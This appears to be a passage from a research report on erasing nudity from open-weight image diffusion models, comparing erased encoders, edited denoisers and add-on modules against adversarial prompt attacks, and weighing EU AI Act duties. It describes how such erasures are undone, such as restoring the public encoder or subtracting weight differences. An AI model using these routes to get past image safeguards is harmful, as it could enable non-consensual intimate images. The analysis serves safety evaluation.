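| Ring-A-Bell, short | EraseAnything | 29.47% | 12.6% | 3.16% |
| Ring-A-Bell, long | ESD | 32.63% | 16.5% | 4.21% |
| Ring-A-Bell, long | CA | 6.32% | 3.2% | 2.11% |
| Ring-A-Bell, long | EraseAnything | 26.32% | 13.3% | 3.16% |
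| MMA | ESD | 7.10% | 2.7% | 3.30% |
| MMA | CA | 3.20% | 1.2% | 4.40% |
| MMA | EraseAnything | 6.60% | 2.5% | 2.50% |

On Ring-A-Bell, every combination did better than predicted, and for EraseAnything the difference is too large to put down to chance. This may be because each erasure slightly weakens the concept in images where neither removes it alone. On MMA there is no sign of synergy. EraseAnything matched the prediction, ESD did slightly worse, and the rate for CA with the erased encoder was more than three times the predicted rate.

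Side effects can also add up when erasures are combined. Adding HiRM-S's encoder to the SPEED U-Net reduced recognition of the celebrities that should have been kept from 88.48% to 79.30%. It did not help to erase the 50 target celebrities, whose recognition was 3.46% before and 3.64% after.

### What each place offers a derivative

The attack rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in this table are averages over the three fixed lists that Farashah and colleagues used. The DreamShaper rates come from the AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE swaps, which used different tests.

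| | Erased encoder | Edited denoiser | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to load it into an existing derivative | Replace the encoder | Add the weight difference, or repeat the erasure | Attach it, if the layer shapes match |
| Attack success in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1% to 56% | 4% to 43% | 3% (GLoCE), 83% (SPM) |
| Attack success in DreamShaper | 44% and 61% | none reported | none reported |
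| Loss of CLIP score in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.35 to 2.28 | 0.17 to 2.65 | 0.09 (SPM), 1.29 (GLoCE) |
| How to remove it | Restore the public encoder | Subtract the weight difference | Leave the module out |

Add-on modules may suit derivatives whose users care about particular styles or characters. When Farashah and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with GLoCE, images in other artists' styles changed by 0.01 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between two images, compared with 0.18 for TEA. GLoCE also changed the Van Gogh images less, by 0.18 compared with TEA's 0.40, so some of its precision came from weaker erasure. GLoCE slows generation by about 20% and SPM by about 5%, while an erased encoder adds no time.

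An edited denoiser is the hardest of the three to undo when someone has fine-tuned the derivative from an erased base, because no public file contains the same fine-tuning without the erasure. If the original base is also public, a user could still calculate $E$ and subtract it, though this might not fully restore the concept.

A host could make SPM harder to remove by fixing its strength at a constant $\gamma$ and merging it into the derivative's weights:

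$$W+F+\gamma\,v_{\text{sig}}v_{\text{reg}}^{\top}.$$

There would then be no separate module to leave out, but the erasure could no longer adapt to the prompt. In the "Mickey" experiment by Lyu and colleagues, images of Snoopy changed more without that adaptation, with an FID of 50.33 instead of 31.28 against the original model's images.

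## What does this imply for releasing erased models with open weights?

An erased encoder only has an effect while it is loaded, so its value in a release depends on who chooses the encoder. People who download the weights choose their own, while the operator of a hosted service chooses for all its users.

### Who chooses the encoder

The text encoder is the easiest part of an erased model to replace because the original CLIP and T5 encoders are public. A user can restore them without training or data, and with very little skill. If the developer changed only the encoder, the result is exactly the unerased model.

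An operator can load one erased encoder and use it for every compatible derivative on the service. Lee and colleagues call HiRM a reusable safety patch, but in their ethics statement they describe its intended use as deployments like this, which a provider or platform controls. Farashah and colleagues also argue for encoder erasure from the operator's point of view, because training happens once, whereas methods that intervene during generation add work to every request.

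To keep the erasure in place, an operator also has to control what users can load. The operator can block learned tokens, ready-made prompt vectors and LoRAs that change the encoder. Another option is to apply only the part of a LoRA that changes the denoiser, though some LoRAs will then work less well. Someone running the model at home has no such restrictions.

Operators also have options that make little sense in a download. SAFREE detects unsafe content in the prompt's vectors and removes it by projection, while TraSCE steers the denoising steps away from the concept. Neither changes any weights, so a user at home can simply not run them. Lee and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

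| Method | Ring-A-Bell, short | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA | I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 47.37% | 40.85% | 30.30% | 0.64% | 0.312 |
| TraSCE | 4.21% | 16.90% | 15.60% | 0.45% | 0.305 |
| HiRM-S | 1.05% | 19.01% | 3.30% | 0.66% | 0.306 |

TraSCE and HiRM-S perform about equally under the tailored attack, differing by only three images, but HiRM-S performs much better on MMA. TraSCE may still suit some derivatives better, because it works with the derivative's own denoiser and doesn't depend on erasure carrying over from another model. This is a guess, since these tests don't cover derivatives.

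### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI tried a more thorough removal in Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It filtered sexual images out of the training data and replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an openly trained alternative. Many users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people and at imitating artists. Version 2.1 followed about two weeks later with a looser filter, but many people kept building on version 1.5.

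This removal was much harder to reverse than erasure in the text encoder. OpenCLIP gives the denoiser 1,024 numbers per position instead of 768, so the old CLIP doesn't fit, and the denoiser had seen few nude images in training. But users who wanted the old behaviour could keep using the older model instead of reversing the removal.

This is only one case, and nudity was not the only reason to prefer version 1.5. Still, it suggests that removal mostly affects people who would have used the new release anyway. If a developer erases a concept from a model that is otherwise no better than its predecessor, some users will probably not switch.

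### Reasons to release an erased encoder

TEA trains in seconds, but testing the result takes longer. The three lists of adversarial prompts that Farashah and colleagues used seem to contain about 1,400 prompts. Running them before and after a swap, at three seconds an image, would take about 2.3 hours for each derivative, not counting the ordinary captions needed to measure damage. A host with 1,000 derivatives would need nearly 100 days on a single graphics processor. It could test its most popular derivatives first, but would then know little about the others.

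**Erasure gives ordinary users a safer default.** Most evidence on erasure concerns attackers, but some misuse takes only a plain prompt. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to such a prompt. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group.

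A default that blocks plain prompts could therefore be useful even if adversarial prompts get past it. But undressing someone in a photograph is image editing, and published tests of encoder swaps cover only images generated from text. An instruction such as "remove her coat" is also worded quite differently from the descriptions of nude scenes in TEA's training pairs. Erasing nudity from the encoder might stop some of these edits, but this would need to be tested separately.

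**One file can serve many models.** This is the best argument for hosts, who would otherwise have to edit each derivative separately. But the file works much better in some derivatives than in others and doesn't fit FLUX.2 at all, which weakens the argument.

### Reasons not to rely on it

One objection is that the effect is partial. In DreamShaper, AdvUnlearn's encoder reduced successful attacks by about a third. A supporter could reply that this reduction is worth having because it has almost no downside, and that an operator can add a filter or an edited denoiser. That reply is good if the operator actually adds one.

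The bigger limit is often how many people use the erased encoder at all. Existing derivatives keep their own encoders unless someone makes the swap. Let $s_i$ be the share of a derivative's nude images that come from one way of running it, such as a particular service or home use, and let $d_i$ be the relative drop there. Then

$$\text{overall relative drop}=\sum_i s_i\,d_i .$$

Suppose services that adopt the erased encoder account for 20% of a derivative's nude images, and adoption reduces the number of these images on those services by 32%. The overall drop is only 6.4%. Perfect erasure would raise it to 20%, so persuading more services to adopt the encoder can matter as much as improving the erasure method.

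There is little evidence that a concept erased from a text encoder stays erased after fine-tuning, so developers have little basis for justifying the erasure by its effect on future derivatives.

Users can undo the erasure, and how much that matters depends on what they want. Erasure won't stop someone who is determined to make nude images and can restore a folder of files. It might still help a person who never wanted such images, or a small business that installs the model and keeps the default settings. Nobody has measured how many users of an erased model put the original encoder back, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

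**False assurance** is the most serious objection, because it could leave people worse off than if the developer had released nothing. Suppose a derivative produces nudity for 20% of the prompts a service receives, and the service's image filter catches 90% of it. The table shows how much nudity would reach users if an erased encoder cut the rate by 32% and the filter still caught the same share:

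| Protection | Images with nudity that reach users |
|---|---|
| Filter only | 2.0% |
| Filter and erased encoder | 1.4% |
| Erased encoder only | 13.6% |

Using the erased encoder alongside the filter helps a little, but replacing the filter with it makes the problem almost seven times worse. The developer's best response is to publish the measured rates with a clear warning to keep other safeguards, though the developer can't make hosts read it.

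Releasing an erased encoder seems worthwhile as an extra layer of protection, particularly for hosts, but the case for relying on it as the main protection in a downloadable model is weak.

### What the European Union now bans

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices.

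The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. It doesn't cover cartoonish depictions or nude images that show no identifiable person. Erasing all nudity therefore goes further than the ban requires. A nudity detection rate also doesn't measure how many images fall under the ban, since NudeNet can't determine whether a person is identifiable or has consented.

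Companies can break either ban by supplying a system whose purpose is to make the banned material. They can also do so by supplying a general system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". The bans apply to users only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

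An ordinary open image model would fall under the rule for general systems, so the question is whether an erased encoder counts as an adequate safeguard. The regulation's introductory text lists safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters. Concept erasure isn't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive. To be adequate, safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood "in each specific case". They should also account for foreseeable ways to bypass them.

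Erasing a concept from the text encoder alone is unlikely to meet this standard. Restoring a public encoder means replacing a few files, which is hard to describe as a significant technical modification. Fine-tuning a model on nude images until the concept returns fits that description better, though the regulation does not define the phrase. Adversarial prompts require no modification. An attack success rate of 61%, as in DreamShaper, would make it difficult to argue that the encoder reliably prevents anything in that derivative.

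According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The final guidelines may clarify what counts as a significant modification.

### Whom the bans reach

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended act, shows that the general exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover systems that fall under Article 5. An open licence therefore doesn't exempt the developer of such a system.

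Some open releases may still be outside the bans because the bans apply only to AI systems. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer who publishes only an encoder, or only weights, could argue that this isn't yet a system. That argument is harder to make for a package that generates images as soon as someone installs it.

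The act also defines placing a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. This definition could exclude some hobbyists who share derivatives. The table gives a reading of the rules that courts and regulators have yet to test.

| Who | Likely position under the bans |
|---|---|
| Developer of an open base model | Needs adequate safeguards if the release counts as a system on the EU market |
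| Maker of a derivative | Has the same duty if the derivative counts as such a system; may not offer one intended for the banned material |
| Service that generates images for users | Most clearly covered, since it supplies a working system and controls it |
| Hub that only stores other people's models | Probably not a supplier of those systems, though other EU law may apply |
| Private person at home | Exempt from the act's duties for users, but criminal law may apply |

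The AI Act's exemption for private users applies to purely personal, non-professional activity. This matters for open weights because an erased encoder is easiest to remove in home use. The Act therefore puts little direct pressure on the people who can most freely undo the erasure, and leaves their regulation largely to other laws.

Suppliers must also be able to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. An erased encoder makes this easier for hosted services, because if a new kind of prompt gets through, the operator can train a better encoder and load it into every compatible derivative the same day. A developer of open weights can publish the new encoder too, but can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. The European Union takes some account of this by requiring only that corrective measures be reasonable for the system and the way it was released, including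 as open source.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, and fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Brussels Times reports that on the first day the Commission also used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about apps that undress people, but none of these four is a model hub.

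It is too early to know how much the bans will change. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, summarising Politico's reporting, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires.

### What a developer could claim about derivatives

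A developer who has tested only the base model can make claims only about the base model. Broader claims need further tests:

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| "The erased encoder reduces nudity in the model we released." | Ordinary and tailored adversarial prompts on that model, with both encoders |
| "It also reduces nudity in this derivative." | The same comparison on the named version of the derivative |
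| "It reduces nudity in most derivatives of this base." | The comparison on a random sample of derivatives |
| "New derivatives will keep the erasure." | Fine-tuning on harmless images and on images of the concept, with the encoder frozen and trained |
| "No model with this encoder can produce nudity." | No practical set of tests could establish this |

The claim about most derivatives requires a pass mark, such as a relative drop of at least 50% with a set limit on quality loss. DreamShaper would fail that mark with AdvUnlearn's encoder, because its drop was 32%. If 29 randomly chosen derivatives all pass, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of derivatives would. Making the same claim about 95% of derivatives takes 59 passes with no failures. A random sample from a list of every derivative would include many that hardly anyone uses, so sampling in proportion to downloads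 would better reflect actual use.

The number of prompts also limits the claim. If a detector flags none of 1,000 images, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 images with no detections.

A test for the EU bans would have to cover more than general nudity. It should include requests for identifiable people and, for models that accept photographs, requests to edit photographs, which consenting adults could supply. Testing for child sexual abuse material is legally sensitive because the test itself could produce illegal images. The regulation leaves room for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) where national law provides a defence for it. A developer would need to confirm that such a defence exists before starting, and shouldn't present a test on adult nudity as a substitute.

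Developers can also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the erased encoder's file, which a host could use to confirm that a derivative contains that file. Saving the same weights in another format changes the checksum, so if the checksums don't match, the host should compare the weights themselves.

Based on existing experiments, an accurate statement about AdvUnlearn might read: "In a 2024 test, loading this encoder into DreamShaper lowered the success rate of adversarial nudity prompts from 90% to 61%. We have not tested other versions of DreamShaper or models fine-tuned from our release. Users can restore the original encoder, and services should keep their other safeguards."
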